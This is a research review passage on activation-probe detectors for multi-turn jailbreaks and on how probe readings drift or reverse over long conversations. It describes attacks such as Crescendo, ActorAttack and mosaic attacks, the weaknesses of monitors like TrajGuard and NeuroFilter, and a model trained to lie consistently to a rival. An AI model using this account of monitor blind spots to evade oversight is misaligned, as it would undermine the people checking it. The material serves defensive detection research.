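Liu and colleagues tested their detector, which combines several layers, on multi-turn conversations, and it reached 97.0% accuracy without further training. But the harmless conversations came from one dataset and the attacks from another, so a classifier could score well by picking up differences in style or format. Readers also can't tell from the accuracy figure alone how many harmless conversations the detector flagged, or at which turn it caught an attack.

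The probes were trained on 1,000 captions of sexually explicit images as harmful examples and 1,000 short, cheerful sentences about home life as harmless ones, so they could learn to flag anything that doesn't resemble a cosy domestic scene. On a mixed collection of tweets and other texts, the detector built on Qwen3-4B caught 99.96% of the harmful texts, but its accuracy was only 84.4%. Together with its precision, these figures imply that about 84% of the collection was harmful and that the detector flagged almost everything. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives a false positive rate of roughly 96%. Results were much better on three collections of image prompts, with no false positives, so the choice of harmless texts affects the outcome a great deal.

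A stricter test would ensure that a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) does this by matching 600 attacks, with an average of five user messages each, to harmless conversations that share their topic but not their intent. No message in the attacks is harmful by itself.

### Jailbreaks that show up during the reply

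A different group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, followed the model's states from the end of the prompt through the reply, token by token. They first mapped a benign and a harmful region, using the activations of 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. For each new token they then calculated

score = (distance to the benign region) − (distance to the harmful region),

where the distances take into account how widely each region spreads in each direction. A rising score means that the state is moving towards the harmful region.

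At the end of the prompt, the model's internal states on jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those on benign prompts. They moved towards the harmful region during the reply, and how quickly depended on the model. In Llama-2-7B the average state stayed on the safe side for more than 37 tokens, while in Vicuna-7B it crossed over almost immediately. The TrajGuard team interprets this to mean that an attacker can disguise a request, but the model has to become specific when it answers.

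Eleven of the 12 attack methods in TrajGuard's main test put the whole attack in a single prompt. The other, ActorAttack, spreads it over several turns by asking about people or things connected with the harmful goal. In Llama-3.1-8B, 79% of ActorAttack attempts succeeded without a defence and 9% with TrajGuard. TrajGuard stops a reply only if the score stays high for three tokens in a row and a language model judge then finds the text unsafe. The score must therefore have stayed high that long in nearly nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that replies in multi-turn attacks generally look benign inside the model.

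Harmless replies can also trigger an alarm. The team set the threshold so that about 0.5% of harmless scores would exceed it, but the false positive rate on their harmless test questions was 18.4% without the judge and 1.0% with it. TrajGuard called the judge 0.47 times per safe question about a sensitive subject and 0.06 times per general instruction. Some of the movement towards the "harmful" region therefore reflects the subject of the reply, and would also occur if the model were giving safe advice about it.

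### Layer, token position or training data?

The three studies disagree in two places.

| Study | End of the prompt | During the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Not measured | Mostly benign with the full history |
| Liu and colleagues | Harm readable | Not measured |
| TrajGuard | Often overlaps with benign | Moves towards harmful |

Token position explains the contrast between Liu and colleagues, who read the end of the prompt, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, who read the reply, but it can't explain everything. TrajGuard's results conflict with each study's results at the position that study used. Position also matters within a study. When Liu and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt instead of using the last token, accuracy on one benchmark fell by about 60 percentage points to 33.2%. They attribute this to dilution, but dilution should push a classifier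 towards guessing, and 33.2% is worse than it would have scored by always giving the same answer. The averaged vectors therefore probably also fell outside the range on which the probe had trained.

The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, reports AUROC values of about 0.9 for harmful intent in both early and final layers, so the information is not confined to one depth. But in Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found that disguising a harmful prompt by placing a disclaimer before it barely affected detection in early layers and sharply reduced it in deeper ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the original model at its last layer, where a similar loss could have made the reply look benign. However, they found the same trend in the hardened model, which they read at layer 20, within the middle range that Liu and colleagues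 consider most informative. TrajGuard uses eight layers that its developers picked with the help of known jailbreaks, which favours layers where a signal exists.

Training data is the more likely explanation, since each team used different examples of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on the text of harmful replies, the TrajGuard team on malicious instructions, and Liu and colleagues on explicit captions. A reply that explains a dangerous process in the tone of a history lesson may differ from the harmful replies in the circuit breaker set but still share vocabulary with malicious instructions. The attacks differed too, and the TrajGuard results come mostly from attacks that disguise the whole request in a single prompt. None of the three teams ran the others' probes on its own conversations. Comparing the probes on the same conversations, using the same model, layer and tokens, would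 show how much of the disagreement remains when only the training data varies.

Part of the conflict may also come from how the studies score their probes. Suppose a probe flags anything above 0.5, and after several turns every attack scores 0.3 and every harmless conversation scores 0.1. The probe misses every attack, but its AUROC is a perfect 1 because every attack scores higher than every harmless conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted tokens on one side of a fixed boundary and had no harmless conversations for comparison, so they could not have detected such a gap between the two groups.

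### Follow-up work on other models

The closest follow-up, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), measures that difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. Husieva and Alvarez recorded activations at the end of the user's message and compared attacks with harmless dialogues. Their probe was a direction, computed by subtracting the average activation for harmless cases from the average for harmful ones. They computed one version from single prompts and another from the final turns of multi-turn conversations.

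Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as the attacks went on, especially with Crescendo and ActorAttack. The direction from multi-turn conversations had the highest AUROC overall, while the one from single prompts performed less consistently across layers and worse in early ones, which suggests that training data matters. Training on multi-turn attacks doesn't remove the problem, because a direction generally worked best on the attack method it came from, and directions transferred poorly between X-Teaming and the other two methods.

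Husieva and Alvarez also varied the context. Separation was best with the full conversation and generally worse with only the latest message, so the earlier messages contribute information about harm at that position. Merging the conversation into one message also generally reduced separation, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues found that merging made almost no difference. The two teams read different tokens and used different measures, so both findings could be correct.

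Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness. Their data shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when deciding how to respond. They also point out that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly, which would improve separation by making the text easier to classify.

A detector designed for single prompts can still fail on such attacks. Sheta and Masoudi applied their gradient-based detector to each user message separately and kept the highest score for the conversation. On successful multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, the AUROC was 0.5018, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.5856 when they also included unsuccessful attempts and 51 entries that consisted of one openly harmful request. Even a few single-turn attacks in a multi-turn test set can therefore make a detector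 look better than it is. Because this detector uses gradients, its failure doesn't prove that activation probes would do equally badly.

No published study appears to have repeated the fixed-reply experiment on a newer model. Husieva and Alvarez used 2024 models about the size of Llama-3-8B, and didn't hold a reply constant while changing the conversation before it. The TrajGuard paper also tested Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, and 10% of ActorAttack attempts succeeded with the defence on. The paper gives no success rate for the undefended model, so it is unclear how many attacks the defence stopped.

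## Does a probe still measure the same thing later in a conversation?

In the Crescendo experiments, a harm probe tended to give the same reply a lower score when more of the conversation came before it. The model may have come to represent the reply as less harmful, or the probe, which was trained on short exchanges, may no longer measure harm after several turns. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem using factuality instead of harm. Whether sound can travel through a vacuum doesn't change during a conversation, so a working probe should give the same result at turn 1 and turn 10.

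### Fitting a factuality direction

The study mainly uses Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in 2025. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true, then removed ambiguous questions by hand. In the resulting set, "Yes" was correct as often as "No", so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes".

They entered each question with both answers and recorded the vector at the answer word, as described earlier. They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the general-knowledge questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and kept the other 10% for testing. Let φ(q, a) = w·h(q, a) + b be the probe's raw score for answer a to question q, before it is squashed to a number between 0 and 1. If a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one, then

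margin = sum over all questions q of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Take an invented question, "Can a crystal heal a broken bone?", to which the true answer is "No".

| Situation | Score of "No" (true) | Score of "Yes" (false) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty chat | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Both scores fall by 3 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| The answers change places | −1 | 1 | −2 |

In both of the last two rows, the true answer scores −1, on the non-factual side. Only the other answer's score shows whether the probe still ranks the two correctly, so a monitor that scores only the answer the model gave couldn't distinguish these cases.

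The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so each question contributes w·[h(q, a⁺) − h(q, a⁻)]. The probe's weights w stay fixed during a conversation, so the margin changes only if the difference between the two answers' vectors changes. A question's contribution becomes negative when that difference turns more than 90 degrees away from w. The model may still keep true and false answers far apart, but the probe now gives the false answer the higher score. A contribution of zero could mean that the two vectors have become identical or that their difference is perpendicular to w.

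The margin is also a sum, so a few questions with large changes can make it negative even if most questions keep the right order.

### Opposite day

In a warm-up experiment, the researchers trained the probe only on questions in an empty chat. They then added a scripted conversation in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The script then gives two examples, and in one of them the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun.

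The announcement alone greatly reduced the separation between true and false answers to the test questions. After the examples, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones. A probe for ethics, trained on yes/no questions about right and wrong, reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. In an ordinary chat that is nearly always the true answer, so the two couldn't be told apart in the training data. They trained a new probe on general questions in empty and opposite-day chats, and labelled the answers by the real facts in both. A probe can do well on this mixture only if its output doesn't depend on the instruction to invert answers. They used the new probe in all the main experiments that followed.

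### Consciousness and chakras

The next two conversations contain no instruction to lie. One is a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma did not write either conversation, so both were off-policy.

In both conversations, the probe still scored true answers to general factual questions clearly above false ones, but this order reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. By the end, it scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. In the consciousness conversation, it did the same for the claim that the model has subjective experiences, which the researchers count as false. That label is disputable, and they added the chakra conversation partly because its questions have clearer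 answers.

The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Empty chat | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, the model also gave more wrong answers to questions about itself, such as whether it is a large language model, as one would expect of a model playing a god.

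The general facts stayed stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer. They picked the one where the probe did best on general questions in the empty chat, on opposite day and in the conversations under study, which favours layers where general facts stay readable. However, the topic questions scored below the general ones at every layer where the probe worked, so the contrast doesn't depend on this choice.

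### Does it matter who wrote the replies?

Lampinen and colleagues tested an on-policy conversation, in which Gemma generated its own replies. They reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation, changing them only where Gemma's replies made it necessary. The topic questions flipped in much the same way.

Identical replies would have produced the same states, so the repeat tests only whether Gemma's own wording leads to a different result from someone else's. The wording made little difference in this conversation, which is encouraging for researchers who replay old transcripts. But this is one conversation on one topic, and Gemma went along with the user. In an attack, a model might refuse where the script has it comply, and a replay would then put it in a state it would never have reached by itself.

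### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another scripted conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin for the consciousness questions swung from one message to the next, depending on which side the model was playing.

A single exchange could also undo part of a long shift. The researchers ended the chakra conversation with a message telling the model it was being evaluated and asking it to review its replies, followed by a scripted reply in which the model criticised them. The margin for chakra questions moved well back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero. The margin for general facts unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a probe score can change without a matching change in the model's answers.

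Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After a user asked for a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model supplied it, answers to questions on that subject hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name moved them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an explicit fictional frame limits how much the representation changes. The stories also differed from the conversations in content, so a stricter test would present the same claims with and without the frame.

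### Steering, other layers and other models

If the meaning of a direction changes during a conversation, interventions that use it may go wrong. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. They steered Gemma at the token before its answer, along a direction that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". This pushed the model towards "Yes" in an empty chat and in the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it pushed the model towards "No" on chakra questions. A developer who had tested the intervention only in the first two settings would have thought it reliable. The experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction causes the model's answers, because the researchers had read that direction at a different token.

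The reversals appeared around layers 24 to 26, about where the probe began to work, and persisted in later layers. They were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4B version, which may have been worse at using the earlier conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty chat, so the longer conversations had no reliable baseline.

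Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, did no better. It looks for a direction that gives consistent scores to opposite answers. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly in an empty chat. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance, even on general questions.

### Changes in what models answer and do

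Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured the same kind of shift through a model's outputs. They asked the model for its position, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked again. They also had it choose between actions that implied a position, such as whether to book a vegan restaurant.

In two of the tasks, the model spent up to ten rounds debating another model or listening to it argue for a position. The questions came from moral dilemmas and from safety prompts that one model had complied with and another had refused. The table gives the share of positions or actions that changed. The persuasion columns cover attempts that relied on relevant facts.

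| Model | Stated position, debate | Behaviour, debate | Stated position, persuasion | Behaviour, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Models also changed their positions after reading, without anyone arguing with them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political positions after reading long texts by political and historical figures, compared with 13.5% for GPT-5. When the models did their own web research, Grok 4 changed 10.8% and GPT-5 changed 1.7%. Geng and colleagues think these changes were smaller because research agents read short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

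They then hid the sentences most relevant to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its positions in this smaller test, about as many as with the full text. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than the particular facts it gives about a question.

In the persuasion task, the models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A model's stated position is therefore an unreliable guide to how far its behaviour has changed. Geng and colleagues left the models' internal states to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether the models' representation of the questions changed or only the positions they adopted.

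### Three explanations for a reversed score

Lampinen and colleagues' results have at least three possible explanations. The conversation may have changed how the model represents the facts, so that it now treats the chakra claims as true. The model may be playing a character, and its activations may reflect what that character would claim. Or the probe may always have measured something that usually accompanies factuality, rather than factuality itself.

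| Explanation | If the speaker or the framing changes | If a new probe is trained on conversations of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The representation of the facts changed | The reversal should mostly persist | It should have trouble recovering the real facts |
| The model took on a role | The score should follow the role | It may recover them, if the role leaves them in place |
| The probe measured something else | The score should follow whatever it measured | It should recover them |

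The swings during the two-sided argument and the partial recovery after the self-criticism are evidence against a lasting change in how the model represents the facts. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation, which also fits the weaker effect of stories. But a probe that measures the expected answer would produce the same swings, because each side of an argument calls for a different answer.

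#### Evidence that the probe measures the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this error arises in a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The truth and the expected answer are identical in every conversation with an ally, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either. With a rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

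Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to the rival every time. In the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with the ally had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with the rival, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the truth could still be read from the model's internal states.

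This second probe also had about twice as much training data, and it may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. That makes simple copying a less likely explanation, although Jayabahu failed to train a model to lie consistently in that version.

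The opposite-day reversal fits this pattern. Lampinen and colleagues trained their original probe only on chats in which the expected answer was the true one, and adding opposite-day chats to the training corrected the problem in that setting. But the corrected probe still reversed in the long conversations about consciousness and chakras. Its training chats inverted either everything or nothing, so it had no examples of the model being wrong about one subject and right about the rest. It could have learned to ignore a general instruction to invert while remaining sensitive to the model's earlier claims about a particular topic. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a probe on the long conversations, so it is unknown whether the real facts about chakras were still readable there.

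Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Representations in Motion* that a model can still represent whether statements are true while giving false answers. They found one factuality direction in Llama-3.1-8B when it was instructed to be honest and another when it was instructed to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers, moved apart in the middle layers and pointed almost opposite ways in the later layers. Probes trained in each condition could still separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained in the honest condition would therefore give reversed scores in the later layers when the model was instructed to lie, even though the information was still there.

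The same rotation appeared when the model was told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion and when it had to describe left and right from another person's point of view. The spatial task involves no dishonesty, so the rotation may reflect a general way of transforming an answer to suit the request. When Yang and colleagues copied activations from a few attention heads in the lying condition into the honest one, both the answers and the rotation shifted towards the lying condition. They interpret this as a sign that the answers and the rotation have a common cause, and don't claim that the rotation itself produces the lie.

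Yang and colleagues' findings don't fully match the Gemma results, in which the probe's readings on the topic questions had already reversed at the first layers where it worked. The two teams used different models and prompts, and Yang and colleagues studied single requests instead of long conversations.

#### Evidence about roles

Taking on a role does not seem to be enough to reverse a model's factuality score. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters. With a suitable system prompt, the model answered as the character in every test of identity. Yet on the truth probe, false claims that the character would have believed still scored close to other false claims, with only a small shift towards true.

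Training the model on in-character answers moved the probe's scores for the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The probe could register larger changes. Its scores for false claims about historical atrocities moved by 0.28 after a different kind of training, which makes a model broadly harmful by teaching it narrow bad behaviour.

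Sturgeon and colleagues read the probe at the end of a statement in the user's message, but they got similar results when they put the statement in the model's own reply. The contrast with Gemma may instead come from the content of the earlier text. A biography gives the model an identity, whereas in the chakra conversation the model had already made the claims in question. A role may have a stronger effect once the model has made specific claims, but neither study tests this directly.

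Roles can also affect what a probe appears to measure. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a general deception probe flagged harmless fiction as deceptive, and even a truthful answer about the aircraft maker Boeing. One proposed explanation is that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, as it might for a company spokesperson. Such a probe measures something real, but its score doesn't show whether a statement is false.

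The evidence so far fits least well with a lasting change in how the model represents the facts. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. They may both be correct, because a probe that partly measures the expected answer will give a different reading whenever a role changes that answer.

### What a changed score means in an attack

If a harm probe's score falls during a jailbreak, the model may represent the request as less harmful, which would help explain why the attack works. Or the score may no longer relate to harm in the same way, which would only explain why the probe fails.

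Context can also change a score for good reasons. If a sentence says the children in a picture are playing in water, a truth probe's score for the next sentence, "The children are wet," should change. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth probes respond to such context, but often to irrelevant sentences too. Whether a message is harmful also depends on context, as the closing questions of Crescendo attacks show.

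In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. They built 423 conversations in which the user supplies the details one message at a time, so they knew exactly when each question became answerable. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions had AUROC values between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and later layers. At the lowest values, the probes usually rated complete questions as less complete than incomplete ones. This happened without persuasion or role-play, just because the information arrived over several turns.

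### How to check a probe during a conversation

One way to check a probe is to ask control questions after every turn, but Lampinen and colleagues' results show that these questions have to cover the subject of the conversation. Someone who checked only their general questions would have thought the probe was working throughout, even as its output reversed on questions about chakras.

A suitable control for an attack would be a pair of requests on the same topic, one clearly harmful and one clearly harmless. If both scores fall by the same amount, the probe still ranks the requests correctly and only its threshold is wrong. If the gap between them closes or reverses, the score no longer means what it originally did for that topic.

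Training a new probe on late turns can then show whether the information is still present. Comparing the two probes on the same held-out conversations gives three informative outcomes.

| Original probe | New probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The score has kept its meaning for these examples |
| Fails | Works | The information is present, but the old direction no longer measures it |
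| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can't find the information at this layer and token, or it had too little training data |

When Kamiński and colleagues retrained probes on the multi-turn conversations, AUROC rose to between 0.925 and 0.935. But a classifier based only on which words the user had typed did just as well, so the higher AUROC doesn't prove that the probes detected anything beyond vocabulary.

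Retraining a probe can also make the model's representation appear to change when it hasn't. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt and trained a new probe for each, using only conversations with the ally. The new probes' AUROC on conversations with the rival ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single fixed probe scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally example correctly, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. The training examples for a new probe should therefore include cases in which the truth and the expected answer differ. For a harm probe, these would include both harmful requests the model refused and ones it answered.

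Whether a probe works outside its original setting can also depend on the layer. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain sentences and tested it on similar sentences in Llama's chat format. It fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 but still had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without a supporting passage in four models. The directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle ones, but they never matched completely. They also differed more when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, so the mismatch may be greatest in conversations where a user tries to persuade the model that a fact it learned is false.

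Retraining on late turns requires labelled examples from long conversations, which are expensive to process. Kramár and colleagues report that training on long texts increased their costs more than tenfold, so they trained on short texts and changed how the probe combined the scores of individual tokens. This change helps when a long text contains only a few harmful tokens, but it wouldn't correct a direction whose meaning had reversed.

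## Does tracking earlier turns help detect an attack?

Husieva and Alvarez's comparison of contexts showed that a probe reading only the newest state still gets some information about the earlier conversation, because attention carries it forward. Storing the earlier states is worthwhile only if they add information that the newest state lacks, such as how far the conversation has moved.

The fairest test would train two detectors on the same conversations, one using only the model's newest internal state and the other using that state plus features from earlier turns, then compare how many attacks each catches at the same false positive rate. The evaluations of the two main detectors that track how the state changes across turns don't quite do this.

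### NeuroFilter and private information

*NeuroFilter* protects AI agents that hold personal data. Whether the agent may disclose a fact depends on who is asking, so a filter can't just search for sensitive words. In the main test, the AI agent has a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent. The AI agent may discuss the patient's policy, current conditions and most recent hospital visit, but not the rest of the medical history. In another test, it arranges an interview and may reveal only which times are free. A prompt counts as an attack if the sender is trying to get information they shouldn't have, even if the AI agent would have refused.

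The single-turn probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the prompt's last token. Its accuracy on insurance prompts was close to 100% in all but the first few layers of GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A general harm probe, trained on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, never exceeded 65% accuracy on the same task in GPT-OSS 20B.

The near-perfect accuracy probably overstates how well the single-turn probe handles new prompts. The insurance data contains only 40 attack prompts and 40 harmless ones, which the developers combined with 200 patient profiles to get 16,000 examples. They made sure that no pair of prompt and profile appeared in both the training and test data, but the same prompt could still appear in both with different patients. If they split the pairs at random, the probe had almost certainly trained on every prompt in the test data.

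#### Multi-turn results

For conversations, NeuroFilter uses the velocity probe described earlier, which scores the change in state at each turn along a learned direction and adds up the scores. The developers generated 80 insurance conversations of 20 turns each, then trained the probe on half and tested it on the rest. The probe flagged every attack within three turns in all three models. It flagged few harmless conversations, though the false-positive rate reached 10% at turn 2 in GPT-OSS 20B. Across ten other random splits of the data, it caught every attack in GPT-OSS and Qwen within two to four turns.

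The paper's comparison with other filters lists a false positive rate of 0.05% for Qwen. That rate is impossible with a test set of 40 conversations, because one false positive would be at least 2.5%. The number is probably the fraction 0.05, or one harmless conversation in 20, which would match the single false positive reported for the same model in another experiment.

Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that reads text, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged all the harmless conversations, although the developers had given it the privacy rules. The velocity probe is clearly better in this setting. But it caught every attack by the third of 20 turns, so it had few earlier turns to use. The attackers' opening messages may already have differed from harmless users' in subject or style, in which case the probe didn't need to track gradual change across turns.

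#### Other attack styles

The developers also ran the insurance probe against live attacks in three other styles: Crescendo, an automated conversational attacker called GOAT, and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which an attacker model tries several versions of a prompt and drops the weaker ones. The threshold chosen on the original conversations was too high for Crescendo and GOAT, and in GPT-OSS the probe needed up to seven turns to flag every attack. When the developers lowered the threshold to zero, so that any net movement in the privacy-violating direction triggered a flag, the probe caught all the Crescendo and GOAT attacks within five turns. But in GPT-OSS, one harmless conversation stayed flagged for the first eight to ten turns instead of the first six.

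This is encouraging, but the new attacks were similar to those in the training data. GPT-4o Mini wrote both sets, and every attack was meant to obtain the same private details. The results don't show how well the probe would detect attacks written by a different model or with a different goal.

#### Mosaic attacks

In a mosaic attack, the attacker splits a forbidden question into parts that each look harmless, then combines the answers. The developers used 450 of these attacks and 450 harmless conversations, with 60% for training. In six models, detection accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. In cross-validation on three of the models, average accuracy over all turns was between 86.8% and 88.8%.

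These attacks are harder for a linear probe because their goals range from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, and the probe has only one direction for all of them. The attacker needs every answer, so even a late flag can be useful. The accuracy figures don't show how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. If they divided equally, a probe with 90% accuracy would flag one harmless conversation in ten.

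#### How much history does the velocity probe use?

As shown earlier, the velocities add up to the newest state minus the starting state, measured along the probe's direction. If every conversation started from the same state, subtracting it would shift every score by the same amount, so the detector would be equivalent to a linear probe on the newest state with a different threshold.

The starting states may differ because each agent has a different patient's records in its context. Subtracting the starting state could help detection by removing some of that irrelevant variation. It would require only that one earlier state, though, not the states between it and the newest one. The developers didn't train a probe on the newest state alone using the same multi-turn conversations, so their results don't show how much the subtraction helps.

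### Adding path length to the newest state

Kulkarni's detector does use the route the activations take across turns, combining the newest activation with the five distance features described earlier, including the path length. Qwen3-235B, a language model, wrote the 1,125 training conversations and 797 test conversations. The test set has 597 attacks in six categories, such as trust building and gradual escalation, and 200 harmless conversations. Many of the harmless ones are also about security, so the topic alone shouldn't identify an attack. Every turn is labelled benign, pivoting (the user is steering towards a harmful request but hasn't made it yet) or adversarial.

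Kulkarni trained a separate XGBoost classifier for each of four models: Mistral 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each classifier builds 300 decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree applies up to six yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether the path length exceeds a certain value. The classifier converts the trees' combined output into a probability, and the detector flags the whole conversation if that probability exceeds 0.5 at any user turn.

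The classifier caught 76.2% of the synthetic attacks using only Gemma's newest activation, and 93.8% when it also used the five history features. With those features, it flagged seven of the 200 harmless conversations (3.5%). This is the most direct evidence that history helps, and it makes sense because the distance from the previous state can't be calculated from the newest state alone.

The size of the gain is less certain. Kulkarni doesn't give the false positive rate of the activation-only version, so part of the improvement could come from flagging more conversations overall, including harmless ones. The paper also reports at least 97% detection in all six attack categories, which is impossible if the overall rate is 93.8%. Elsewhere it lists 89.2% detection at 0.5% false positives for Gemma, presumably from another version of the classifier. In those results, detection for the other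 three models ranges from 93.9% to 95.5% with at most 2% false positives, so good performance on the synthetic data doesn't depend on one model.

#### Catching an attack before the harmful request

The detector flagged 22% to 26% of the synthetic attacks before the first adversarial turn. These conversations averaged 1.9 pivoting turns. Kulkarni then generated 329 conversations averaging 6.7 pivoting turns, and early detection rose to between 66% and 83%, with an average warning of 1.3 to 1.6 turns.

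Much of this increase would occur even if the detector were no better at recognising a long approach, because more pivoting turns give it more chances to raise a flag. If each pivoting turn had the same independent chance of triggering the detector, a 24% chance over 1.9 turns would imply about 13% per turn and about 62% over 6.7 turns. The rest of the increase may come from accumulated movement, or from differences in how the language model wrote the longer conversations.

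### Why distance alone flags harmless conversations

When Kulkarni removed the activations and kept only the five history features, the classifier still caught 87% to 93% of attacks, but it also flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. The features measure how far and how quickly the state moved, but not where it went.

If a user plans a holiday, asks for a packing list in French and then pastes in a spreadsheet error, the model's internal state probably moves a long way at each step. In an attack, the user might start with cloud security and end by asking how to avoid a company's monitoring. The two paths could be equally long, so a classifier would need information about the topic at some point in the conversation to distinguish them. The newest activation supplies that information.

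The rule for flagging a conversation adds to the problem because it requires only one turn above the threshold. A harmless chat with ten user turns therefore gives the classifier ten chances to flag it wrongly. Path length also never falls, so it stays high even if a user changes the subject several times and then stays on one topic.

Simpler methods showed the same pattern. A fixed threshold on path length, with no trained classifier, caught 99% to 100% of attacks in a mixed test set and flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations. A classifier that used only word frequencies caught 95.1% and flagged 58.6%. Catching most of these attacks is therefore fairly easy, and the main advantage of combining activations with history is fewer false alarms.

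Kulkarni calls the long paths of attacks "adversarial restlessness" and argues that the detector relies on movement instead of content. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses an activation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 1,000 most important of 65,536 features reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but the remaining features could contain much of the same information. Content features accounted for 93.9% of the importance that the classifier assigned, and history features for 6.1%. The many false positives without activations also suggest that content matters a great deal.

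### From synthetic to real conversations

When trained only on synthetic conversations, the detector was useless on real ones because it flagged 99.1% of the harmless conversations in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with language models.

Kulkarni then trained on a combination of the synthetic set, 1,200 LMSYS conversations and 300 from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks that use strategies such as role play and misleading arguments. On a mixed test set of 1,797 conversations, Qwen gave the best result, with 89.4% detection and 2.4% false positives. Detection with the other models ranged from 85.3% to 87.7%, with 2.8% to 4.0% false positives.

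The detectors' performance varied widely between the sources in the mixed result. On LMSYS conversations alone, they caught only 52% to 58% of the attacks and flagged 4.9% to 6.9% of the harmless chats. The separate results for Qwen also imply a higher overall false positive rate than the published 2.4%. Its detector flagged 2.0% of the 200 harmless synthetic conversations and 5.4% of the 634 harmless LMSYS ones, which is about 38 in total, or 4.6%. The same calculation for attacks gives 89.5%, almost exactly the published detection rate, so the discrepancy affects only the false positives.

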